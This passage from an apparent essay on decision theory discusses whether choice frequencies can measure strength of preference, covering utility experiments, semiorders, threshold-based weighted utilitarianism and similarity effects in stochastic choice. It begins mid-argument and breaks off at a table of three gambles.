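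The evidence on whether people meet these conditions is mixed. Ryan describes an experiment by Schmidt and Neugebauer, who gave 24 people the same 28 choices between gambles on three consecutive days. Many of the choices tested ordinary independence, the rule that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble should not change which of them a person prefers. Most violations came from people who had also changed their answers from day to day. This suggests that noise explains many apparent failures of expected utility, but it does not show that people satisfy strong independence. The drinker, for example, violates strong independence even though her majority choices satisfy the ordinary rule. Ryan also cites studies with contrary results and notes that Fechnerian models do not easily explain why people so rarely choose a gamble that is plainly worse than the alternative.

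### Early experiments

The first attempt to measure utility from repeated choices predates Debreu's theorem. Mosteller and Nogee (1951) published the results in *An Experimental Measurement of Utility*, and the gambler with the 10.6-cent threshold was one of their subjects. They ran the experiment at Harvard from February to May 1949, with ten undergraduates and five National Guardsmen (Moscati, *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*). The experimenters showed each person a hand of poker dice and offered him a bet on whether he could beat it by rolling five dice. He lost 5 cents if he failed and won a prize of between 2.5 cents and $5.07 if he succeeded. He knew the odds and could always decline.

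Moscati traces the experimenters' treatment of indifference to Thurstone. They counted a person as indifferent to a bet when he accepted it half the time, and calculated the utility of the prize x from the equation

u(0) = P(lose) × u(−5 cents) + P(win) × u(x).

The experimenters set u(0) at 0 and u(−5 cents) at −1, so when a person is indifferent to a bet, the utility of the prize equals the odds against winning. If he is indifferent when he has one chance in three of winning, for example, the prize has a utility of 2. For someone who valued money in proportion to its amount, that prize would be 10 cents. By varying the hand, they found the prizes with utilities of 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 101.

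They concluded that utility was measurable, but they derived the sizes of the differences from expected utility theory. They used the choice frequencies only to locate the point of indifference, and the scale did not depend on how quickly acceptance rose on either side of that point. The experiment therefore left open whether choice frequencies themselves measure differences in utility.

Even as a measurement of utility from gambles, the experiment had weaknesses. Davidson, Siegel and Suppes (1955), in *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility*, objected that assigning the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3 to four outcomes does not show that the intervals between them are equal. Equal intervals have consequences for other choices, which the experiment did not test systematically. Nearly every choice was also between betting and not betting, so a liking or dislike for gambling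 would have distorted the utilities. The utilities were also calculated on the assumption that people did not distort the odds. One could just as well assume that utility is proportional to money and use the same answers to calculate how people distort the odds.

Davidson and Marschak designed their experiment with choice probabilities in mind. In a pilot study, they offered people the same pair of bets repeatedly, and people almost always gave the same answer, apparently because they remembered their earlier answer. Nearly every estimated frequency would have been 0 or 100 per cent, so in the main experiment they never repeated a pair and did not estimate choice frequencies.

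The experimenters looked for cycles, in which a person picks A over B, B over C and C over A. Seventeen Stanford students each made 319 choices between bets for small amounts of money, and 304 of those choices tested for cycles. A die decided each bet. It had one nonsense syllable on three faces and another on the other three, which was meant to make people treat the two outcomes as equally likely. Some sets of three choices compared three bets. Others compared three differences in utility, on the principle that if someone chooses an even chance of A or D over an even chance of B or C, the difference in utility between A and B is larger for them than the difference between C and D.

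| Cycles in 76 sets of three choices | Average |
|---|---|
| Expected from random choice | 19 |
| Expected under strong stochastic transitivity | 10.45 |
| Observed when comparing bets | 7.88 |
| Observed when comparing utility gaps | 8.12 |

The figure of 10.45 assumes that every set of probabilities compatible with strong stochastic transitivity is equally likely. The report's text compares it with 10.4 and 10.7, but the report's table shows that those two numbers are percentages of the 76 sets. Under a decision rule with a 10 per cent error rate, 15 of the 17 students passed the test of strong stochastic transitivity on bets, and 15 passed it on gaps.

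These results rule out random choice but provide little support for a difference scale. Someone with a rigid ranking would produce no cycles and pass the tests, although her frequencies would all be 0 or 100 per cent. Someone who always took the bet with the smaller spread between its outcomes would also pass. Davidson and Marschak considered such policies and found that no student followed one consistently. They also acknowledged testing only consequences of the quadruple condition, not the condition itself. The proportion of cycles fell from 13.4 per cent in the first session to 7.4 per cent in the third. This is also a problem, because a chooser who becomes more consistent with practice has no single long-run frequency to estimate.

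### What the theorem earns

On one reading, Debreu's theorem derives cardinal utility from choice alone, which economists had long maintained was impossible. In 1935, R. G. D. Allen wrote that comparisons between increments of preference had no expression in a person's acts of choice and could rest only on introspection or questioning. But choice frequencies are facts about acts of choice, and under the theorem's conditions they determine more than a ranking. *Probabilising the consumer* (Lenfant 2018) presents Marschak's work in the 1950s as a search for this kind of route to cardinal utility. The approach appealed to Davidson and Marschak because it did not require gambles, so the measurement did not have to involve attitudes to risk.

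Baccelli and Mongin interpret Debreu's theorem more cautiously. They argue that a utility scale gets its meaning from the axioms behind it, and Debreu's axioms concern only choice frequencies. The theorem would apply equally well to how often chess players beat one another, and the resulting numbers would have nothing to do with preference. To interpret differences in utility as strengths of preference, we must also assume that a stronger preference produces more frequent choice and that nothing else affects the frequency.

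They add that inconsistent choices do not, in general, yield even an ordinal scale, so it would be paradoxical for them to yield a cardinal one. This argument has less force where the theorem applies, because the quadruple condition implies strong stochastic transitivity. A person who meets the condition therefore has a consistent ranking, in which one option ranks above another if she chooses it over the other more than half the time.

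The need for the extra assumption is clearest in Thurstone's handwriting example, where better specimens are harder to judge. The gaps in excellence between neighbouring specimens are unequal, but the frequencies depend only on how many places apart two specimens stand, so they satisfy the quadruple condition. We can also make the options rich enough by adding a specimen at every level of excellence between and beyond the originals, with dispersion that grows steadily with excellence. The theorem then guarantees a difference scale that is unique up to its zero and unit, but this scale spaces the original specimens equally, although the gaps in excellence are unequal. More data would only confirm the equal spacing, because the error comes from dispersion that grows with excellence, the quantity the observer wants to measure.

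## Can the smallest noticeable difference serve as a unit of value?

Debreu's scale requires exact choice frequencies for very many pairs. It might be enough to record only whether a person reliably prefers one option in each pair. The smallest difference that produces a reliable preference could then serve as the unit of value. *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (Luce, 1956) develops a theory of preferences recorded this way.

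*Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic* (Suzuki, 2010) quotes his best-known example, in which a man prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. Someone prepares 401 cups for him. The first contains one cube of sugar, and each later cup contains a hundredth of a cube more than the one before. He cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so he is indifferent between them, yet he prefers the first cup to the last. His indifference is therefore not transitive. He can be indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, without being indifferent between A and C.

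If indifference meant equal utility, all 401 cups would have the same utility. More plausibly, each hundredth of a cube lowers the value of the coffee by an amount too small for him to detect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* describes a harsher case from the philosopher Warren Quinn. A man wears a device that causes pain and has settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may turn it up one setting, adding negligible pain, in exchange for $10,000. He can never turn it down. Every step seems worth taking, but he may end up in such pain that he would give back all the money to return to zero, so the small increases in pain must matter.

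### Counting thresholds

A semiorder is a preference in which A beats B only if its utility is higher by more than a fixed threshold. If we use the threshold as the unit,

A beats B exactly when u(A) − u(B) > 1.

Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes proved in 1958 that a person's preferences among finitely many options fit this formula if and only if they meet three conditions:

- No option beats itself.
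- If A beats B and C beats D, then A beats D or C beats B.
- If A beats B and B beats C, then any other option D either loses to A or beats C.

The formula implies the last condition because A and C are more than two thresholds apart, so D cannot be within one threshold of both.

To measure a large gap, the observer looks for options in between. Suppose x beats a, a beats b, b beats c, and c beats y. Each of these four steps is more than one threshold, so the gap from x to y is more than 4. If the observer can also get from x to y in five steps with no reliable preference at any step, the gap is at most 5. Suppose the same method puts the gap from y to z between 1 and 2. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, use these figures to show that we can meaningfully call the gap from x to y larger than the gap from y to z, though the ratio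 could be anything from 2 to 5. Longer gaps give tighter ratios. If one gap is 40 to 41 thresholds and another is 10 to 11, the first is between 3.6 and 4.1 times the second.

Gaps smaller than a threshold remain loose. Here are two scales for five cups of coffee:

| Cup | First scale | Second scale |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| R | 1 | 1 |
| S | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| T | 2 | 2 |

Both scales imply the same three reliable preferences: S beats P, T beats P, and T beats Q. We can still rank cups that are less than a threshold apart. Q must be better than P, for example, because S beats P but not Q. But Q is halfway from P to R on the first scale and only a tenth of the way on the second.

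Adding more cups would not fully determine the scale. We can stretch and squeeze it however we like within one threshold, provided we keep the order and repeat the same distortion in every other threshold. Argenziano and Gilboa therefore call the utilities "almost unique", which makes them nearly cardinal. This near-uniqueness depends on having options in between. If the observer has only three drinks, each noticeably preferred to the next, the two gaps could be any size above 1.

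### Where the threshold comes from

Reliability increases gradually, so the observer has to pick a rate that counts as reliable, usually 75 per cent, as with weights. In a Fechnerian model, a person chooses A over B more than 75 per cent of the time exactly when A's utility exceeds B's by more than a fixed amount, 1.10σ in the logit model and 0.67σ in the probit model. The relation "chosen over more than 75 per cent of the time" is therefore a semiorder.

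The cut-off discards information. The tea drinker takes tea over coffee 73 per cent of the time, which counts as indifference, and tea over milk 88 per cent of the time, which counts as preference. If the observer raises the cut-off to 90 per cent, both count as indifference, and the threshold becomes 2.0 times as large in the logit model and 1.9 times as large in the probit model. Argenziano and Gilboa mention that one could also use every cut-off at once. As the cut-off approaches 50 per cent, the threshold shrinks towards zero, and so does the imprecision within it. But the observer then needs the exact frequencies that the cruder record was meant to avoid.

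### Is every threshold worth the same?

The formula gives every threshold a size of 1, but we cannot tell from preferences alone whether this is right. In Luce's theory, the just-noticeable difference may vary with the level of utility. If it does, we can usually stretch the scale until the difference is constant, and the stretched scale fits the same preferences. With Thurstone's handwriting specimens, for example, an observer who set the threshold rate at 71 per cent would count every step as one unit, even though the gaps in excellence are unequal.

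A more serious problem is that counting thresholds puts the tea drinker's preferences in the wrong order, if strength means how much she would give up. She always takes the larger of two vouchers that differ by ten cents, so the gap between them is more than one threshold. The gap between tea and coffee is less than one threshold, yet she would pay thirty cents to have tea instead of coffee.

We cannot fix this by stretching the scale. Suppose we offer her coffee alone, coffee with ten cents, and coffee with twenty cents. She always takes the extra money when the drink is the same, so each offer beats the one before. The last condition for a semiorder then requires tea either to lose to coffee with twenty cents or to beat coffee alone. It does neither, because she values tea at thirty cents more than coffee but takes it over coffee less than 75 per cent of the time.

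In *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market*, an earlier draft of their paper, Argenziano and Gilboa (2016) distinguish two reasons why a person may have no preference. She may be unable to tell the options apart, as with neighbouring cups of coffee, or she may see clearly that they differ but consider them equivalent. The semiorder formula treats both as closeness in utility. The drinker choosing between tea and coffee can certainly taste the difference, but she has difficulty weighing one flavour against the other.

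One response is to let the threshold depend on what is being compared. *Intransitive indifference with direction-dependent sensitivity* (Koida, 2021) develops a theory of choices between gambles in which the just-noticeable difference depends on the direction of the change. The threshold can then be larger when each option is better in some respect than when one option is better in every respect. This fits the tea drinker's choices, but the threshold is no longer a common unit, because thirty cents would be worth at least three thresholds when she compares amounts of money and less than one when she compares drinks.

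### Adding thresholds across people

The threshold has also attracted utilitarians, who want to add up different people's gains and losses. Ordinary utility scales do not allow this, because each person's scale has its own arbitrary unit. The economist Francis Edgeworth proposed a common unit in 1881: "Just perceivable increments of pleasure, of all pleasures for all persons, are equateable." He offered this as a first principle, without trying to prove it.

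Ng (1975), in *Bentham or Bergson*, derived it from a principle about majorities. If at least half of the people prefer one state of affairs to another, and nobody has the opposite preference, then society should prefer it too. Suppose two people out of four each gain slightly more than one threshold and the other two each lose slightly less. Only the winners notice, so society is better off. If the gains are slightly less than a threshold and the losses slightly more, society is worse off. Provided that social welfare changes smoothly, it must stay the same when two people gain exactly one threshold and the other two lose exactly one. We can then make two such changes in a row:

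| Person | First change | Second change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Ben | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Cara | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Dan | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Neither change affects social welfare, so the two together do not affect it either. Society must therefore be indifferent when Ann gains two thresholds and Dan loses two. The same reasoning works for any two people, so social welfare depends only on the total number of thresholds. Ng and Singer (1990) defend this argument in *An argument for utilitarianism*. The argument works only if society's indifference is exact and transitive, even though each person's is not.

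Argenziano and Gilboa (*Economic Journal*, 2019) derive the same total from a different axiom. They assume that society's preferences also form a semiorder. Their axiom, Consistency, covers changes that affect only one person's goods. Society prefers such a change if and only if that person does. The "only if" means that society must ignore any change the person cannot notice.

Let W be society's utility, with society's own threshold set to 1. Suppose that improving one person's situation by exactly one threshold raised W by less than 1. A slightly larger improvement would then be noticeable to the person but not to society. If it raised W by more than 1, a slightly smaller improvement would be noticeable to society but not to the person. Consistency rules out both cases, so W must rise by exactly 1, whatever other people have. If δ₁ is the first person's just-noticeable difference on her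 own utility scale, δ₂ the second person's, and so on,

W = c + u₁/δ₁ + u₂/δ₂ + … + uₙ/δₙ.

Each person's weight is the inverse of their just-noticeable difference. The formula holds for allocations that differ by a whole number of thresholds for each person. For allocations that differ by other amounts, the theorem guarantees only that W rises smoothly with each person's utility.

One example concerns two colleagues, Jim, who uses a wheelchair, and Bob, who can walk. There is one parking space beside their building. Suppose the alternative is 400 metres away, and that Jim notices every extra 10 metres while Bob notices every extra 100. Parking far away is worse by 40 noticeable differences for Jim and by 4 for Bob, so Jim should have the near space. If we added up metres instead, it would make no difference who had it.

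Argenziano and Gilboa call their result weighted utilitarianism, while Ng calls his unweighted. In a 2024 paper comparing the two, Ng explains that they differ only in units. He measures everyone's utility in thresholds from the start, so he doesn't need to divide by them later. He also points out that Consistency is reasonable only if people care only about their own goods. If one person's smoking bothers her neighbour, society should not consider her preferences alone. Ng proposes to hold other people's utility levels fixed instead of their goods.

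### Why should finer discrimination count for more?

The parking example is persuasive because the person who notices more also suffers more. But noticing and suffering don't always vary together. Suppose two patients are in equally severe pain, and one takes a drug that makes it hard for him to keep track of how he feels, so he needs a larger change in pain before he can reliably say which of two moments was worse. The formula then gives less weight to relieving his pain than to relieving the other patient's, although both are in equal pain.

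Choice probabilities measure a utility gap only as a multiple of the noise in a person's choices, so a small threshold may mean that she cares a great deal or that she chooses consistently. Practice alone could change the weight this formula gives her. The students in Davidson and Marschak's experiment chose more consistently by the third session, and a person who improved in that way would have a stronger claim on society's resources without caring more about anything.

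Argenziano and Gilboa raise a similar difficulty. Two people are to share two bottles of wine, one exquisite and the other ordinary. The connoisseur perceives many thresholds between them and the novice few, so the connoisseur should get the better bottle. They accept that this seems unfair, and suggest that this is because the novice could learn to appreciate good wine, while the connoisseur may have learned to because he could afford to drink it. In their two-period model, a person's sensitivity to good wine rises towards a limit as he drinks more of it. The best policy may be to give the novice some good wine early, so that both people can enjoy it later.

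This answers the objection for novices who can learn. Someone whose B is close to zero still gets the ordinary wine, and the model gives no reason to think this is fair. The model also assumes that each grade of wine the connoisseur can distinguish adds as much to his life as any other noticeable improvement. But he might be able to distinguish twenty grades and care little which one he drinks.

Consistency already treats different people's thresholds as equal, so it does not settle these questions. Argenziano and Gilboa acknowledge that it does so implicitly. The axiom requires society's single threshold to match Jim's when only Jim is affected and Bob's when only Bob is affected. A planner who knows that Bob is slow to notice harm could reasonably refuse to be equally slow on his behalf. In their 2016 draft, Argenziano and Gilboa say that thresholds make comparisons between people meaningful,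 but that this alone does not show that society ought to use them. They argue separately that using them makes ethical sense, based on examples such as the parking space and on the theorem, which depends on Consistency.

The claim that choices alone are enough also needs qualification. Ng accepts it in principle for people who care only about their own goods, but says that market data are usually too coarse to reveal thresholds, so experiments may be necessary. Thresholds are harder to infer from choices about money. Argenziano and Gilboa argue that an extra dollar makes a noticeable difference to a starving person but not to someone who already consumes $500 worth of goods a day. The rich person might well not notice the difference in what he consumes, but he would still choose $501 over $500 if he saw the figures side by side.

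### An impossibility result

Even if we accept thresholds as the unit, the principles that support adding them up conflict. Alexandrie (2023), in *Two impossibility results for social choice under individual indifference intransitivity*, published in *Social Choice and Welfare*, proves this with three axioms:

- Consistency, as above.
- Indifference Agglomeration: if society is indifferent to a change in one person's goods and to a change in another's, it is indifferent to both changes together.
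- Weak Majority Preference, which is Ng's principle about majorities.

Consistency is incompatible with each of the other two if people's indifference is intransitive and society's preferences meet the second or third condition for a semiorder.

Two people are enough to show why. Suppose each can have a good, middling or poor option, worth 1.2, 0.6 and 0 thresholds. Each prefers good to poor but is indifferent between neighbouring options. Write (good, middling) for the outcome in which the first person gets the good option and the second gets the middling one. By Consistency, (good, middling) beats (poor, middling), and (middling, good) beats (middling, poor). The second condition for a semiorder then requires at least one of the following:

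- (good, middling) beats (middling, poor);
- (middling, good) beats (poor, middling).

But in both comparisons each person moves between neighbouring options and notices no difference, so Indifference Agglomeration requires society to be indifferent. The proof for Weak Majority Preference has the same structure.

Applying each method of adding to this example shows what we lose by using it. One society prefers an outcome only if its total is more than one threshold higher, in keeping with Argenziano and Gilboa's theorem. Another prefers any outcome with a higher total, as Ng's argument implies.

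| Axiom | Total must be more than 1 higher | Any higher total is better |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Satisfied | Violated |
| Indifference Agglomeration | Violated | Satisfied |
| Weak Majority Preference | Violated | Satisfied |

The society with a threshold prefers (good, middling) to (middling, poor), because the totals are 1.8 and 0.6, even though neither person has a preference between the two. It is also indifferent between (good, poor) and (poor, middling), although the first person prefers (good, poor) and the second is indifferent. The society without a threshold avoids both results, but it counts improvements that the recipient cannot detect.

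Argenziano and Gilboa had already rejected the majority principle. With two people, it allows society to take a cent from someone who does not notice and give it to someone who does. They think this feels deceptive, because unnoticed losses may become noticeable in the long run. This concern also gives them a reason to reject Indifference Agglomeration. Ng replies that such a transfer is a real improvement if it has no other bad effects. He adds that his principle would not let society enrich one person by taking a cent from everyone else, because it requires at least half of the people to gain noticeably.

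Ng's own position is harder to maintain, because he calls both Consistency and the majority principle compelling. Alexandrie notes that the impossibility also applies to Ng's revised version of Consistency, which holds utility levels fixed. Ng could avoid the contradiction by applying Consistency to what he calls intrinsic preferences, the ones people would have if they could detect every difference, because those preferences are transitive. But intrinsic preferences contain no thresholds, so Consistency would then give no reason to count one person's just-noticeable difference as equal to another's.

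## Why does similarity between options change how often the better one is chosen?

Tea is worth thirty cents more than coffee to the tea drinker, but she picks coffee with an extra ten cents over coffee alone more reliably than she picks tea over coffee, because the two coffee options differ only in the money. Similarity also matters when people choose among more than two options, and the best-known objection to Luce's rule involves a choice among three.

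### Debreu's three recordings

Luce's choice axiom implies that the ratio of tea choices to coffee choices stays the same whatever else is on the menu. In a 1960 review of Luce's book, Debreu described a listener for whom this seems wrong, in a passage that Kruis, Maris and colleagues (2019), in *The physics of (ir)rational choice*, quote in full. The listener picks one of three recordings and then hears it. One is a Debussy quartet. The other two are of Beethoven's eighth symphony, played by the same orchestra under two conductors, F and K. When he can choose between only two recordings, he takes

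- Debussy over F 3/5 of the time;
- Debussy over K 3/5 of the time;
- F over K half the time.

Under Luce's rule, he chooses each recording in proportion to its value v. The first frequency makes v(Debussy) 1.5 times v(F), and the last makes v(F) equal to v(K), so we can use values of 3, 2 and 2. With all three recordings on offer,

p(Debussy from all three) = 3 / (3 + 2 + 2) = 3/7, or 43 per cent.

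A man who prefers Debussy to either Beethoven recording would therefore usually hear Beethoven. If the shop stocked recordings of the symphony by ten conductors, he would choose Debussy only 13 per cent of the time. It seems more likely that he would choose a composer first, and so take Debussy 3/5 of the time and each of the two original Beethoven recordings 1/5 of the time when only those two were available.

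Economists usually tell the story with buses, following a 1974 paper by Daniel McFadden. *A Conditional Probability Hierarchy for Stochastic Choice* (2026) describes a traveller who flips one coin to choose between a bus and a taxi, and another to choose between a red bus and a blue one if both are available. The odds of choosing the blue bus over the taxi fall from 1:1 to 1:2 when the red bus is added. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) still treats this paradox as a serious limitation of Luce's model.

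The psychologist Amos Tversky generalised Debreu's example in 1972. His similarity hypothesis, as Davis-Stober, Marley and colleagues restate it in *An Illustrated Guide to Context Effects*, is that a new option takes proportionally more choices from an option it resembles than from one it doesn't. For example, when K becomes available, F's share of the choices that go to either F or Debussy falls from 40 per cent to 25 per cent. Tversky's evidence included a 1963 experiment based on Debreu's suggestion and described in *Probabilities of Choices Among Very Similar Objects* (Becker and DeGroot, 1974). But Davis-Stober and colleagues point out that Tversky predicted a loss for both similar options, while much of his own data shows a loss for only one.

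Luce's rule fails here because it treats the disturbances to the three recordings as independent, so each extra Beethoven recording gets its own chance of seeming better than Debussy on a given evening. But a listener in the mood for a symphony will think better of both Beethoven recordings, so the second adds little to Beethoven's chances. Kruis and colleagues instead propose that the two Beethoven recordings suppress each other in the listener's mind, and that he stops deliberating as soon as only one recording remains active. Their model gives Debussy a probability of 3/5. If the listener deliberated indefinitely, it would give 3/7, as Luce's rule does.

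None of this affects what we can infer from choices between two options. The listener's three pairwise frequencies fit the logit model perfectly, with a gap of 0.41 between Debussy and each Beethoven recording and no gap between F and K. The error comes from applying the same formula to his choices from all three recordings. When all three are available, he chooses Debussy three times as often as F, which the logit model would convert into a gap of 1.10, 2.7 times the gap from the pairs.

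When some options are similar, the one chosen most often may not even be the preferred one. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, describe a traveller who chooses a bus over a train 60 per cent of the time, whatever the colour of the bus. When offered the train and three buses of different colours, he takes the train 40 per cent of the time and each bus 20 per cent. An observer who saw only these shares would conclude that he prefers the train to every bus.

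### A pony and two bicycles

Similarity also affects choices between two options. This threatens the measurement of strength of preference more directly than the problems above, which an observer could avoid by offering only two options at a time. The statistician L. J. Savage gave the standard example in a letter to Luce. A child cannot decide between a bicycle and a pony. The shopkeeper brings out a second bicycle, identical except that it has a bell, and the child still cannot decide between a bicycle and the pony. But when a parent limits the choice to the two bicycles, the child immediately takes the one with the bell.

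Suppose the child takes the plain bicycle over the pony half the time, and the bicycle with the bell over the plain one every time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires the child to take the bicycle with the bell over the pony at least as often as the larger of these two frequencies, which here means every time. But a bell is not enough to settle a hard choice between a bicycle and a pony, so the child will still sometimes take the pony, and the condition fails.

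Changing the link function cannot fix this. In *Extending the Bounds of Rationality*, Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006) explain that the condition follows from a much weaker assumption than the Fechnerian one, namely that each option has a single number and the frequency of choosing A over B rises with A's number and falls with B's. Since the child chooses evenly between the plain bicycle and the pony, the two would have the same number, and the child would have to choose the bicycle with the bell over each of them equally often.

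Measuring strength of preference by choice frequencies can give absurd results when some options are more alike than others. Suppose a child chooses a bicycle with a bell over the same bicycle without one 99 per cent of the time, and over a pony 52 per cent of the time. The logit model would make the first preference 57 times as strong as the second. But the child is evenly split between the plain bicycle and the pony. If those two are equally valuable to the child, the bicycle with the bell is better than each of them by the value of the bell, so the two preferences are equally strong.

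The economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen had made the same point in 1958 with baskets of goods. A shopper may hesitate between two baskets because comparing them involves many trade-offs, and adding a little to one basket does not resolve them. But she will always choose the enlarged basket over the original. Georgescu-Roegen made this an axiom, and Lenfant explains that it holds however small the addition is because the shopper can read a label or use scales instead of relying on her senses. The tea drinker can likewise read the amounts on two vouchers, but she has no such way to measure how much she prefers tea to coffee.

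### Rectangles and gambles

In 1969, Tversky and Edward Russo tested the effect of similarity on a task with correct answers. *Moderate Utility*, by He and Natenzon, uses the experiment as an illustration. Tversky and Russo showed prison inmates in Michigan many pairs of rectangles and asked them to pick the one with the larger area. In one set of three, two rectangles had equal areas but different shapes, and the inmates picked each over the other half the time. The third rectangle was slightly larger. Inmates correctly picked it 85 per cent of the time when it was paired with the rectangle of similar shape, but only 67 per cent of the time when it was paired with the one of different shape.

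The difference in area was the same both times, yet both the logit and probit models would estimate the first difference to be about 2.4 times the second. Because the areas can be measured, we know these models are wrong and that the inmates chose more reliably when the shapes were alike. Differences in taste among the inmates cannot explain the result, because the question was factual.

There is no such check on the value of a gamble, but Soltani, De Martino and Camerer (2012) came close to one in *A Range-Normalization Model of Context-Dependent Choice*. They tailored a pair of gambles to each of 21 students at Caltech. The safe gamble gave a 70 per cent chance of $20. The risky one gave a 30 per cent chance of a larger prize, set so that the student would like both gambles equally. In the main part of the experiment, the student studied this pair and a third gamble for eight seconds. One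 of the three then disappeared, and the student had two seconds to choose between the other two.

In a third of the trials, the gamble that disappeared was the safe or the risky one, so the student had to choose between the third gamble and whichever of the pair was left. Soltani and colleagues included these trials only to disguise the purpose of the experiment and left them out of their analysis. He and Natenzon report how often students chose the third gamble in such comparisons:

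| Third gamble | Chosen over the safe gamble | Chosen over the risky gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the safe one in both prize and chance | 95% | 78% |
| Worse than the safe one in both prize and chance | 4% | 33% |

Each third gamble resembled the safe gamble more closely than the risky one, and students chose more consistently when the alternative was the safe gamble. The tailoring was imperfect, and most students did not choose the safe and risky gambles equally often, but these frequencies still violate strong stochastic transitivity. If students chose the safe gamble over the risky one at least half the time, they should have chosen the better third gamble over the risky one at least 95 per cent of the time, but they did so 78 per cent of the time. If they chose the risky gamble over the safe one at least half the time, they should have chosen the risky gamble over the worse third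 gamble at least 96 per cent of the time, but they did so 67 per cent of the time.

The percentages combine the choices of all 21 students, so differences in taste that the tailoring missed may account for part of the shortfall. The students had also just seen the gamble that disappeared. In the main trials, seeing a gamble made students more likely to choose another that was better than it in both respects. This probably raised the figure of 78 per cent, so the true effect of similarity may be larger.

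Violations of strong stochastic transitivity are common in other experiments too. Rieskamp and colleagues report them in 25 per cent of sets of three gambles for money, 26 per cent of sets of three gambles for cigarettes, and 46 per cent of sets of three celebrities whom people might talk to for an hour. Chance alone would produce some violations, because observed frequencies only approximate the true ones, so these counts are less informative than the pattern of the violations. They tend to appear where one pair is much easier to compare than another. He and Natenzon give the example of female túngara frogs choosing between recorded mating calls. The frogs chose call B over A in 63 per cent of trials and A over C in 84 per cent, but they chose B over C, which were less similar than A and C, in only 69 per cent.

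### Dividing by distance

The psychologist Henry Halff proposed a formula in 1976 that allows for similarity:

p(A,B) = F((u(A) − u(B)) / d(A,B)).

Here d(A,B) is the distance between the two options, a measure of how different they are. For a given utility gap, a larger distance brings the choice frequency closer to one half. F is an increasing link function, as in a Fechnerian model, which is the special case where all distances between different options are equal. The distance from A to B must equal the distance from B to A, and the distance from A to C can't exceed the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C (the triangle inequality).

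Several older models fit the formula, including the full form of Thurstone's law, which economists call covariance probit. In this model, the distance between two options is the standard deviation of the difference between the reactions to them, which shrinks as the correlation between those reactions rises. An inmate who overestimates one tall rectangle will probably overestimate another, so rectangles of similar shape are close together. If the reactions to all three rectangles have the same dispersion, and reactions to rectangles of different shapes are uncorrelated, a correlation of 0.82 between the reactions to the two similar rectangles would account for the figures of 85 and 67 per cent. This explanation isn't available in Thurstone's Case V, which sets every correlation to zero.

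Nested logit, which McFadden introduced in 1978, sorts the options into groups called nests. Two options in different nests are at a distance of 1, and two options in the same nest are at a distance λ between 0 and 1. This gives the ordinary logit formula with the gap divided by λ for pairs within a nest. The same number also addresses Debreu's objection. If the two Beethoven recordings form a nest and have equal utilities, then

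p(Debussy from all three) = 3 / (3 + 2 × 2^λ).

| λ | Debussy from all three | Beethoven recording that is better by 0.1, over the other |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 51% | 55% |
| 0.1 | 58% | 73% |
| 0.02 | 60% | 99% |

When λ is 1, the model is Luce's. As λ falls towards 0, Debussy's share rises to the 3/5 that seemed natural, and the listener notices smaller and smaller differences between the Beethoven recordings. So the failures in menus of three and in pairs can have a common cause.

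Tversky's own model, elimination by aspects, makes it easy to calculate the choice probabilities in the bicycle example. The chooser picks a desirable aspect at random, with more important aspects more likely to be picked, and discards every option that lacks it. She repeats this until one option is left. An aspect that two options share can't eliminate just one of them, so the distance between them is the total importance of the aspects they don't share. If being a bicycle and being a pony each have an importance of 10, and the bell has an importance of 1, the model gives the following.

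| Pair | Utility gap | Distance | Gap / distance | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle with bell over plain bicycle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Plain bicycle over pony | 0 | 20 | 0 | 50% |
| Bicycle with bell over pony | 1 | 21 | 0.05 | 52% |

The bell creates the same gap in the first and last rows. It decides the first choice because the options are otherwise identical, but barely affects the last because those options differ in many other ways. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Similarity and Comparison Complexity*, similarly treat options as easier to compare when they share features or when one comes closer to being better in every respect.

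### What the formula rules out

A model with a separate distance for every pair still restricts how often each option can be chosen. For a finite set of options, He and Natenzon proved that such a model can fit a person's choices exactly when they satisfy moderate transitivity. This condition says that if she chooses A over B and B over C at least half the time, she must choose A over C more often than the smaller of those two frequencies, unless all three frequencies are equal. If the two frequencies are 60 and 80 per cent, she must choose A over C more than 60 per cent of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity would require at least 80 per cent.

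The triangle inequality explains why the smaller frequency sets the limit. The utility gap from A to C is the sum of the gaps from A to B and from B to C, while the distance from A to C is at most the sum of the two distances. So the ratio for A and C is at least

(gap from A to B + gap from B to C) / (distance from A to B + distance from B to C).

This ratio can't be lower than the smaller of the other two, just as the average speed over a journey can't be lower than the speed on its slowest stretch. He and Natenzon also proved the harder converse, that whenever the frequencies are moderately transitive, some combination of utilities, distances and link function reproduces them.

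With three options, the frequencies with which the better option wins each pair can be ranked in six orders. Strong stochastic transitivity allows two of these orders and moderate transitivity allows four. Weak transitivity allows all six, since it requires only that A beats C at least half the time if A beats B and B beats C at least half the time. Moderate transitivity becomes more restrictive as options are added, and with five options it allows fewer than one in 17 of the orders that weak transitivity allows. If we drop the triangle inequality and let the distances take any positive values, weak transitivity is the only restriction left.

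The choices in the rectangle, gamble and frog examples all satisfy moderate transitivity. The rectangles are a weak test because one of the frequencies is 50 per cent, so the larger rectangle only has to be chosen over the one with a different shape more than half the time. The frogs are a stricter test, where the condition requires at least 63 per cent and the observed frequency is 69.

One of Rieskamp and colleagues' own illustrations fails. It uses three gambles with nearly equal expected winnings:

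| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| A | 29% | $3.00 |
| B | 5% | $17.50 |
| C | 9% | $9.70 |

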